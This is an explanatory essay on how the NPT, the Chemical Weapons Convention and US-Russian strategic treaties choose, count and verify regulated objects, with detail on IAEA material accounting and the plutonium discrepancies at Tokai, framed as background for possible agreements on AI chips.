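# What nuclear and chemical arms control treaties count, and what follows for AI agreements

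## What a treaty counts and what it is meant to prevent

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit, ban or destroy weapons, or the materials and machines that could make them. Governments negotiate these treaties because they fear particular events, such as another country building a nuclear bomb, an army releasing poison gas, or a nuclear power launching a first strike, which is a surprise attack meant to destroy another's missiles before anyone can fire them. Inspectors cannot count events that have not happened, and they cannot examine a government's intentions. Negotiators therefore choose a regulated object, something physical that must exist before the event can happen, then write a definition of it and agree on limits that outsiders can check.

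The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors enforce it by tracking uranium and plutonium. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans a class of weapons, and much of its inspectors' work is visiting chemical plants that handle listed substances. Washington and Moscow signed strategic arms treaties to make nuclear war less likely, and under them they counted missiles, bombers and launchers. Some researchers now study these choices as precedents for agreements on AI. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) asked whether nuclear inspection methods could carry over to the specialised chips on which companies train large AI models.

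The object a treaty regulates never matches the danger exactly. A country can hold tonnes of plutonium in old reactor fuel and have neither a bomb nor a plan for one, while a few kilograms in an unmarked building might be the start of a weapon. It also matters when an object begins to count. Under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START; U.S. State Department, *START Treaty*), a missile silo began to count once workers had finished digging it and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after digging began if that came sooner. According to the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA 2022), full accounting of uranium begins when the uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so that accounting does not cover ore in a mine.

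### Bombs, poisons and missiles

A nuclear explosion needs a material whose atoms split when struck by neutrons and release more neutrons, which keep the reaction going. In practice this means plutonium or uranium rich in one isotope, uranium-235. (Isotopes are variants of an element that differ in the weight of their atoms.) Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment plants, most of which now use centrifuges, raise that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapon designers prefer something near 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both. The conventional border between low and high enrichment is 20%.

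Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in reactors when the common isotope uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so every power station that burns uranium makes some. A chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the spent fuel, and it can then go into fresh reactor fuel or a weapon. A country with a civilian power programme may therefore get most of the way to bomb material without breaking any rule. The quantities needed are small by industrial standards. The IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the rough amount from which someone might make one bomb.

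Chemical weapons are made from more ordinary materials than nuclear weapons. The CWC defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Chemists make agents such as sarin and mustard gas from simpler compounds, called precursors, some of which have large lawful markets. Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas, is also used in inks. Some poisons need no further processing. Armies released chlorine in the First World War, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. A list of banned substances could not cover such cases without shutting down much of the chemical industry, so the CWC treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose and a quantity consistent with that purpose.

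People often confuse the parts of long-range nuclear forces. The warhead is the explosive device. On a long-range missile, each warhead rides inside its own re-entry vehicle, a casing that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. The missile is the rocket, and it may carry several re-entry vehicles aimed at different targets. The launcher fires the missile, and can be a silo, a submarine tube or a heavy truck. Treaties distinguish land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles from submarine-launched ones, and treat heavy bombers as a third category. A missile or bomber that carries warheads is called a delivery vehicle. These distinctions matter for a first strike. One missile with ten warheads could in principle destroy ten silos, so the side that attacks first could destroy more missiles than it uses. A treaty that capped only the number of missiles would leave much of that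 danger in place.

### Three regimes

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, entered into force on 5 March 1970 and became permanent in 1995. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in exchange the treaty confirms their right to nuclear energy. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, the accounting, inspection and surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, though they may volunteer civilian sites for inspection.

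The Straits Times' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* puts the membership at 191 countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. The total includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and whose status the other members have never formally settled. Iran may be the next to leave. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reported that on 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal. Iran was still a member at that point.

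The CWC entered into force on 29 April 1997 and created its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). All members have the same obligation to give up chemical weapons and destroy any stocks they have. The World Federation of United Nations Associations' handbook *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2026), which reprints an OPCW background paper, counts 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified the convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last of them, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. Since then the OPCW's work has shifted towards preventing anyone from making chemical weapons again, which means monitoring industry.

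The third regime is a succession of treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, with no agency in charge. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a first agreement in 1972, which each side checked from a distance, with no right to visit the other's bases. START, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994 to 2009, also let American and Russian officials inspect each other's sites. A looser treaty in 2002 capped warheads but not launchers. New START replaced it in February 2011 and expired in February 2026.

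Article II of START limited both launchers and warheads, though people often describe the treaty as limiting only launchers. Each side could have at most 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, and at most 6,000 warheads "attributed to" them. The two governments agreed in advance how many warheads each type of missile would count as carrying, then multiplied that figure by the number of missiles. For example, the limits on the heaviest land-based missiles were 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads, or ten per missile, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* is therefore right that the old treaty did not limit warheads directly. New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually mounted on missiles, still counted each bomber as one warhead, and limited the total to 1,550. Neither treaty restricted warheads that a side had taken off its missiles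 and put into storage.

### Declarations and the ways to test them

All these systems except the earliest SALT arrangements start with a declaration, which is a state's own report of what it holds and where. For example, a country with a standard NPT safeguards agreement must send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force, and further reports as the stock changes. New START's equivalent was a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of missiles, launchers and bombers.

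A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a government reports 500 kg of plutonium in a single store. The report is correct if inspectors measure 500 kg there, and complete only if the country has no other plutonium. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the store, but to check completeness they have to look for material the state did not declare. For many years the IAEA concentrated on declared sites. It set out to strengthen its checks on completeness in 1993, after undeclared material and activities had come to light in several countries. Iran is a current example. Inspectors found traces of uranium at places it had never declared, and in June 2025 the agency's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations, citing its failure to cooperate over those places. The activities mostly took place more than 20 years earlier, and Iran maintains that it has always complied.

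Routine inspections test whether a state's declarations are correct. At an enrichment plant, IAEA inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's records, then check the location, quantity and composition of the uranium. The agency usually gives at least 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, but it may make some visits unannounced. Similarly, New START inspectors could pick one missile at a declared base at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, which the hosts could cover as long as the number remained clear.

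Challenge inspections are meant to find what a state has left out of its declarations. Any CWC member that suspects another of breaking the treaty may request one at short notice, at any facility on the other's territory, declared or not. The right is useful only if members are willing to use it. In April 2018 the United States fired missiles at sites it linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme without first requesting a challenge inspection. Paul Walker of the environmental organisation Green Cross International asked why it had not requested one if it knew enough about the facilities to bomb them, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines his question. The closest nuclear equivalent is the special inspection, which lets the IAEA go beyond its ordinary access when a state's information is inadequate. The IAEA must consult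 the state first, and needs its agreement for access to additional locations.

States also watch each other without permission. National technical means is the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. The standard example is a satellite photographing a field of missile silos, and such observation was the main check available under SALT. Later treaties made this observation easier. New START required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites had a better chance of following it. The IAEA has no satellites of its own, so it buys commercial images, and member states may share intelligence with it.

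An item is dual-use when it has both civilian and military uses. A centrifuge plant, for example, can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors who find one learn little until they know what its owner does with it. An intercontinental missile silo has no comparable peaceful use, so it goes into the total once an inspector or a satellite has found it. The main difficulty under the NPT and the CWC is therefore telling lawful use from unlawful use, a problem that mostly did not arise under the strategic arms treaties.

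### Checking what is declared, finding what is not

Any treaty of this type raises the questions of whether inspectors can check the objects a state has declared, and whether they or anyone else can find the objects it has not. The IAEA glossary lists similar objectives for countries under full safeguards. Inspectors should detect the removal of declared material from declared sites, and they should detect undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. Secret production at a declared site falls between these two cases. For example, an operator might put extra uranium into an inspected reactor to make undeclared plutonium.

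The historical record is better evidence that inspectors can verify what a government shows them than that they would find what it hides. Baker examined three families of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, the American-Soviet and American-Russian limits, and bans on nuclear tests. In each family, the strongest widely used system of checks had no known major failure and caught the few known attempts at serious violation. The IAEA's older system, designed around declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the governments gave up their weapon programmes, or outsiders discovered them, before any produced a bomb. These findings rest on a handful of cases and cannot include violations that nobody has discovered.

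## Why nuclear safeguards follow material

Before the NPT, IAEA inspectors checked specific items that one country had supplied to another. The agency's Statute, in force since 1957 and summarised in the IAEA's 2001 glossary, gave it the job of ensuring that materials, equipment, facilities and information supplied through it served no military purpose. Two governments could also ask the agency to check a sale they had agreed between themselves. The agency published its rules for this work in 1965 as Information Circular 66 (INFCIRC/66) and extended them in 1966 and 1968. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, describe the result as a system built around facilities, with separate procedures for each type of plant.

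Under an INFCIRC/66 agreement, inspectors watch only the items that the agreement covers. If a country imports one research reactor and builds a second by itself, inspectors would follow the imported reactor and its fuel but would have no right to enter the other one. With the agency's consent, a state could even withdraw safeguarded material and replace it with an equivalent amount of unsafeguarded material, which makes sense only if the state keeps a separate stock that nobody inspects. India and Pakistan, both outside the NPT, still have agreements of this type.

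The NPT's requirement was broader. Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in all their peaceful nuclear activities. Source material means natural uranium, depleted uranium (what remains after enrichment has removed much of the uranium-235) and thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into the bomb-usable isotope uranium-233. Special fissionable material means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. INFCIRC/153, the model agreement that the agency published in 1972, set out procedures for meeting this obligation, and agreements based on it are called comprehensive safeguards agreements. Under these agreements, inspectors follow the material from place to place, whoever supplied it, and they inspect reactors and fuel plants because material passes through them. The swaps ended because these states no longer had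 a lawful peaceful stock outside the system to swap with.

INFCIRC/153 covers more objects than INFCIRC/66 but forbids fewer uses. The older INFCIRC/66 agreements rule out any military use of the items they cover. Under INFCIRC/153, diversion means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors can therefore conclude that diversion has occurred without finding a bomb workshop, for example if 8 kg of plutonium has left a store and the government cannot account for it.

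### The case for following material

The argument for basing safeguards on nuclear material is that it is the hardest ingredient of a bomb to obtain, every route to a bomb requires it, inspectors can measure it, and tracking it intrudes less on industry than wider inspections would.

History supports the claim that getting the material is the main difficulty in building a bomb. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and only a small part on the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs. The IAEA also treats material as the main obstacle. When it estimates how fast a state could turn diverted material into bomb parts, it assumes that the state has already built the workshops, tested the process on substitute metals, and made and assembled every non-nuclear component, so only the material is missing. However, a country that already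 runs enrichment or reprocessing plants for its power stations has largely overcome this difficulty. Safeguards can give warning if such a country diverts material, but they do not make the material any harder for it to get.

Nearly every route to a nuclear weapon also requires nuclear material, since even hydrogen bombs use a fission explosion as the trigger. In one acquisition path described in the IAEA's glossary, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. Each step involves nuclear material that inspectors can look for. The legal definition of nuclear material has a small gap, because the Statute's categories leave out neptunium and americium. Both elements form in reactors and have some isotopes that can undergo fission, and according to the glossary, americium may have potential for use in an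 explosive. The agency therefore monitors separated neptunium and americium under a different scheme.

The more serious problem is that a route can use only material the state never declared, as Iraq's did until it was discovered in 1991. Bytchkov and Carlson trace part of this weakness to the way the agency read INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 2 of the model agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, while paragraph 28 sets the objective of detecting diversion. Inspectors worked from paragraph 28 and in practice narrowed it to detecting the removal of one significant quantity of safeguarded material from a facility. Following material does not require such a narrow reading, but it did make it easy to start from the material already declared.

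Inspectors can measure nuclear material most reliably when it is in solid items. Uranium and plutonium can be weighed, and their radiation helps to identify them. Inspectors can also count fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that go into a reactor) and test whether any are dummies. In plants that handle powders, gases and liquids, every measurement carries some error (see the next section). According to *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a policy institute in Washington, the IAEA fully met its quantity goal in 2000 at 34 of 38 conversion and fuel fabrication plants, 3 of 4 reprocessing plants and 6 of 9 enrichment plants. Inspectors therefore fell short of their own standard at a third of the enrichment plants, though nine plants are too few for firm conclusions and missing the goal is not evidence of diversion.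 The IAEA no longer publishes these results (FDD found none in the agency's report for 2015), so outsiders cannot tell whether performance has improved.

Finally, following material was supposed to keep inspectors out of most of a company's business. The state gives the agency design information for each facility, and the agency uses it to choose where to measure material as it enters, moves through and leaves. Inspectors can largely leave the rest of the process alone. This works well at power reactors. FDD's tables show that in 2015, in the countries where the IAEA was most confident that nothing was hidden, inspections took 1,136 person-days at the 169 power reactors the agency evaluated, or about seven days each, and 567 person-days at the five enrichment plants, or about 113 each. The burden is therefore light for most operators and heavy for the few whose plants can make bomb material,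 which seems reasonable. But inspectors who go only where declared material flows will seldom come across a workshop that handles something else.

### How much material, and how fast

*Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative tutorial, quotes the agreement's objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities. To plan inspections, the IAEA needed numbers for both "significant" and "timely".

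A significant quantity is the agency's term for roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. The conversion time is the agency's estimate of how long a prepared state would take to turn a given form of material into finished metal parts. The timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should be able to detect the sudden removal of one significant quantity. The amounts and conversion times below come from the 2022 glossary, and the timeliness goals are the agency's traditional ones.

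| Material | One significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or uranium-233 | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | One month |
| Plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg, 8 kg or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
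| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium | 3–12 months | One year |
| Thorium | 20 t | 3–12 months | One year |

For enriched uranium, the limit applies to the weight of uranium-235, not the total weight. One significant quantity is therefore about 42 kg of uranium at 60% enrichment, but 1.5 tonnes of reactor fuel at 5%. The uranium-235 threshold is higher for reactor fuel because the fuel would need much more enrichment before anyone could use it in a weapon.

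The two kinds of goal correspond to two ways of diverting material. A state might take a whole significant quantity at once, which the glossary calls abrupt diversion. Inspectors make frequent checks during the year to catch this. A state might also take small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the accounting period, usually a year. Inspectors look for this loss when they draw up the balance for the whole period. In either case, they have to allow for concealment. For example, an operator might borrow material from another site for the duration of an inspection or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies.

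When inspectors miss a verification goal, they cannot say that all the material is still there, although the missed goal does not prove that any has gone. This happened in Iran after military attacks on several of its nuclear facilities. On 30 July 2025, the IAEA wrote to Tehran to point out that its timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that verification of Iran's declared stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025). In February 2026, the agency was still describing the steps it wanted Iran to take so that safeguards could restart, including a special report on Iran's enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026).

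Inspectors who meet the one-month goal might still discover a theft of highly enriched uranium metal after the bomb parts are ready, if a state can make them in seven to ten days. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency's estimates already treat diversion as one step in a capable state's plan, chosen to succeed with little risk of discovery before at least one bomb exists. The estimates leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the device, which gives inspectors a little more time. But for metal the margin is thin or absent, and the goal works mainly as a deterrent, because a state could not count on remaining undiscovered for long.

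Critics also argue that the significant quantities themselves are too high. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and later designers learned to use less. A government that removed 7 kg might have a weapon while staying under the IAEA's threshold. The IAEA replies in its glossary that the figures allow for unavoidable losses during conversion and manufacture, and should not be confused with critical masses (the least material that can sustain a chain reaction). This is a fair reply for a country making its first bomb with untested methods, which would probably waste some of its plutonium, but it is less convincing for a country that has a proven design or can recover its scrap.

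The threshold is a planning figure, though, not an allowance, and inspectors who found 3 kg missing would still demand an explanation. A lower figure would require more inspections and finer measurements, which would be hardest for large plants that process plutonium in bulk. The agency would also miss its goal at more sites. Whether a lower figure would make the world safer depends on whether governments funded the extra work or grew used to the failures.

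### Where safeguards start, and what they leave out

Full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment, so it normally leaves out yellowcake, the concentrate that mines usually sell. States must report all yellowcake imports, and exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, unless the purpose is specifically non-nuclear, but inspectors do not keep accounts of it as they do for fuel. The reasoning is that ore is bulky, the quantities are vast and a weapon is still many steps away. But ten tonnes of natural uranium make one significant quantity, and a hidden conversion plant could start from this unaccounted material. States that accept the Additional Protocol, a later agreement with wider reporting duties, must also report on their mines and concentration plants.

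Some material can be exempt from safeguards because it is of little use in making a bomb. A state may ask the agency to exempt gram quantities inside instruments, or plutonium containing more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off too much heat for a weapon. It may also request exemption for other material up to set limits. If the state later wants to process exempted material or store it with safeguarded material, safeguards apply again. Safeguards end altogether once the agency determines that the material has been used up, diluted beyond any relevant nuclear use, or become practicably irrecoverable.

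The exemption for military reactors is much larger. The NPT forbids nuclear explosives, and a submarine reactor is not an explosive. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 therefore lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid. The state must first promise not to use the material for weapons. It must also make an arrangement with the agency, specifying as far as possible how long or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply. The agency reports the arrangement to its Board of Governors. Safeguards are supposed to resume when the material leaves that use.

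The exemption for submarine fuel is probably the weakest point in the design. American and British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, and a country without nuclear weapons that used the same fuel could keep bomb-usable material away from inspectors for years without breaking any rule. Australia and Brazil both plan to operate nuclear-powered submarines. INFCIRC/66 would not have allowed the material in a submarine at all, because it prohibits every military use.

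### The size of the system

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025, according to Sada Elbalad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement. Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations. For 2024, the IAEA had reported more than 3,000 verifications at just over 1,300 places, so inspectors had more places to check but did not carry out more verifications. Massimo Aparo, the agency's head of safeguards, mentioned limited resources when he presented the 2025 results. The material under safeguards passed 200,000 significant quantities some years ago, and most of it is plutonium in spent fuel.

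The agency showed a video at its safeguards symposium in November 2026 that put the number of states at 191 and gave an idea of the daily work. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images. Cameras and seals help inspectors confirm that material they have already measured has not been moved.

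The IAEA can conclude more about some states than others. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2025, 138 also had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of these, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. *EU statement agenda item 5c*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the same count. For the other 63, and for 32 states without a protocol, the IAEA could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use.

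The agency could not draw a conclusion for 11 states. These countries have little or no nuclear material and still use an old version of an annex called the small quantities protocol. According to the IAEA, the old text suspends the state's duty to send an initial report on its material and the agency's right to carry out checks there. The Board decided to revise the text in 2005, but each country has to accept the change itself. Four did so in 2025: Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia. Three other NPT members without nuclear weapons had not yet brought a comprehensive agreement into force.

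## How inspectors balance the books for nuclear material

The IAEA relies mainly on bookkeeping to conclude that a country's declared nuclear material is still in peaceful use. In its *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the agency compares this work with financial accounting and stock control, but warns of vast differences. One is that a plant operator can only estimate how much plutonium is dissolved in a tank, whereas a bank can count its money exactly. The operator keeps the first set of accounts, the state reports them to the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors check both the accounts and the reports.

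### The ledger and the stocktake

Nuclear sites are divided into material balance areas for accounting. Under INFCIRC/153, it must be possible to determine how much material is in each transfer into or out of an area and, when necessary, how much is inside it. A whole site may be one area, or a fuel plant may have several, such as one for powders and another for finished fuel. A state can also ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without studying the step itself.

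Each area has key measurement points, where material is in a measurable form. At a fuel plant, these might be the scales where cylinders of uranium arrive, the store for finished fuel and the outlet for waste. The operator records the material in batches. For enriched uranium, it records both the total weight and the weight of uranium-235, so it cannot swap enriched uranium for the same weight of natural uranium without falsifying the books.

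The state then sends the IAEA inventory change reports, which list what has entered and left each area. Increases include imports, deliveries from other areas and plutonium formed in a reactor. Decreases include exports, shipments, measured waste and uranium that a reactor has consumed. The agency checks the shipments that one area reports against the receipts that another reports, including across borders. The two figures may differ. In an example from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, the shipper states that a drum holds 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg. The 5 kg gap goes into the accounts as a shipper/receiver difference.

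Adding these changes to the last stocktake gives the book inventory, meaning what should be there. To find out what is there, the operator carries out a physical inventory, usually once a year, by measuring everything in the area. Inspectors come at the same time or shortly afterwards to check the results. According to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, this takes about a week at a large plant, including the time to clean out the equipment. The operator can then calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

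MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships out 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the stocktake finds 597 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. A negative MUF means that the operator found more than expected, which also needs an explanation.

### Whole items and loose material

At most reactors and fuel stores, the material stays inside sealed fuel assemblies that nobody opens. Inspectors call these item facilities. They count the assemblies, check their identities and test some of them. For spent fuel in a pool, they can look for the blue glow that radiation produces in water, which helps to tell real fuel from dummies. The MUF at an item facility should be zero, and any other figure means that something is wrong, although the cause may be a clerical mistake. (AI chips,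 which also come in separate units, would fall on this side of the line.)

Counting fuel assemblies does not show how much plutonium they contain, so the operator calculates the amount from the reactor's records, mainly of the heat it has produced. An error in that calculation stays in the books until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel, perhaps decades later, and measures the plutonium for the first time.

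Bulk handling facilities, which include enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants, process uranium or plutonium as powder, gas or liquid. The material keeps changing shape and container, and some of it sticks to the equipment. This residue, known as holdup, collects in cracks, corners and pores, and may come out only when workers take the equipment apart. Scales, sampling and laboratory analysis also introduce errors. Inspectors therefore expect some MUF at a bulk facility, and an operator who reported exactly zero every year would probably arouse suspicion.

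### Checking the operator's figures

An operator who wants to steal material can keep listing it in the books after it is gone. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring the containers themselves. Or the operator can record the true, lower stock and let the loss appear as MUF, hoping that the IAEA will attribute it to measurement error. The glossary calls this second method diversion into MUF.

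Inspectors cannot measure every container, so they choose some at random. The IAEA's basic formula for the number to check is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

The number of containers inspectors must check depends on how many are in the group, how many a thief would have to empty to get the target amount, and what chance of missing the theft the International Atomic Energy Agency is prepared to accept. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. A thief would have to empty at least four cans to get one significant quantity (8 kg). For a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors must check 44 of the 100. For a 50% chance they need to check 16, and for a 20% chance only six. The agency uses all three levels.

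A thief could also take 80 g from every can. Inspectors could then find the theft by measuring any one can, but only with an instrument that can detect a 4% shortage. Inspectors therefore combine methods. They may test many containers with a quick radiation detector to find empty ones, then weigh a few precisely and send samples to a laboratory. Gamma rays help to identify the isotopes, and neutron counts help to show how much material there is. The most exact laboratory methods dissolve the sample, so inspectors can use them on only a small part of the stock.

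Once inspectors have measured a container's contents, they try to avoid measuring them again. They close the container with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. Some seals are simple wire or fibre loops with unique markings, while others contain a battery-powered circuit that records each opening and closing. Cameras cover places where people would have to move material, and radiation detectors can count spent fuel as it leaves a reactor that refuels while running. These measures are meant to maintain what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. A broken seal or failed camera may be an accident, but inspectors usually have to measure the contents again to be sure nothing is missing. If that would be very difficult, for example with fuel in a heavy storage cask, the agency may use two independent monitoring methods in case one fails.

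### How much could be missing without an alarm

At a bulk facility, inspectors have to decide whether the MUF is small enough for measurement error to explain it. They start by estimating its standard deviation, usually written σ, by combining the errors in all four terms of the balance. This shows how widely the MUF would vary if nobody had taken any material.

If nothing is missing, the MUF should follow a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose the agency raises an alarm whenever the MUF exceeds 1.645σ. Chance alone will produce a result that high about 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. If someone has removed an amount L, the curve has the same shape but is centred on L. For the MUF to have a 95% chance of exceeding the alarm threshold, L must be at least 1.645σ above that threshold, so the detection limit is 3.29σ. A smaller loss may still trigger the alarm, but with a lower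 probability.

The IAEA has published expected uncertainties for the balance at each type of plant, which it derived from operating experience in the 1970s. A fuel plant that processes 300 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% enrichment handles 12 tonnes of uranium-235. The expected uncertainty is 0.3%, so σ is 36 kg and the detection limit is about 118 kg, or 1.6 significant quantities. A reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year has an expected uncertainty of 1%, so σ is 80 kg and the limit is about 263 kg, enough for some 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Kuperman and colleagues give 246 kg for a plant reprocessing 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which implies slightly less than 8 tonnes of plutonium in the fuel.

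The same formula shows how large a plant can become before its detection limit passes one significant quantity.

| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty | Yearly amount at which the limit reaches one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11.4 t of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7.6 t of uranium-235 (190 t of uranium at 4%) |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg of plutonium |
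| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 240 kg of plutonium |
| Scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

Commercial uranium plants are fairly close to their threshold, but a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year is more than thirty times above it. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, the operator would have to measure a year's plutonium to within about 0.03%. The expected uncertainty is 1%, so a loss of 8 kg would set off an alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more than the false alarm rate. At the fuel plant, the loss of one significant quantity (75 kg of uranium-235) would set off the alarm about two times in three.

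The agency can accept more false alarms to miss fewer thefts, or the reverse, but it cannot reduce both without better measurements. The IAEA's 2001 glossary set the false alarm rate at 5% or less, while the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. At 1%, the limits in the two examples rise to about 143 kg and 318 kg. A lower false alarm rate does have advantages, because false alarms interrupt production, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many may ignore them or switch the system off.

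According to its 2001 glossary, the IAEA counted its quantity goal as met if inspectors had carried out all the checks prescribed for that type of plant and had resolved any anomaly of one significant quantity or more in time. A large reprocessing plant could therefore meet the goal even if its accounts alone would not have revealed the loss of 8 kg.

### Missing plutonium at Tokai and Thorp

The best-known discrepancies come from plants run by governments and companies that cooperated with inspectors. The details here are from Kuperman and colleagues, who oppose building more such plants in worrying countries until safeguards improve, and so had reason to look for failures. They do not report plutonium theft in any of these cases.

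At Tokai in Japan, the state-owned company PNC opened a plant in 1988 to make reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, known as MOX. Plutonium powder soon collected inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. PNC and the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States designed a system to measure the powder from outside, but its measurements were uncertain by about 15% overall. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. The uncertainty on that amount was about 10 kg, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

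The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the plutonium directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The company then shut the plant, replaced old gloveboxes and spent $100 million on the work. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, which could still be more than one significant quantity. PNC's explanation was largely right, but confirming it took more than two years, while the agency's goal is to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within one month.

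PNC also had scrap at Tokai that, according to press reports in the mid-1990s, contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, much of it too impure for the detectors to measure well. Measurement errors ranged from 10% to 50% for the worst material, compared with the 4% the IAEA expects for scrap. Even at 10%, the detection limit for 150 kg would be about 49 kg, or six significant quantities. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme under which PNC would make the scrap uniform enough for laboratory analysis.

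The discrepancy at Tokai's older reprocessing plant was larger and had built up more slowly. In January 2003, Japan reported that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the spent fuel should have contained. The shortfall was nearly 3% of the total, or about 25 significant quantities. A few months later the government reduced the figure to 59 kg. It attributed 12 kg to plutonium stuck in the fuel's metal cladding, 106 kg to liquid waste, and 29 kg to decay into americium.

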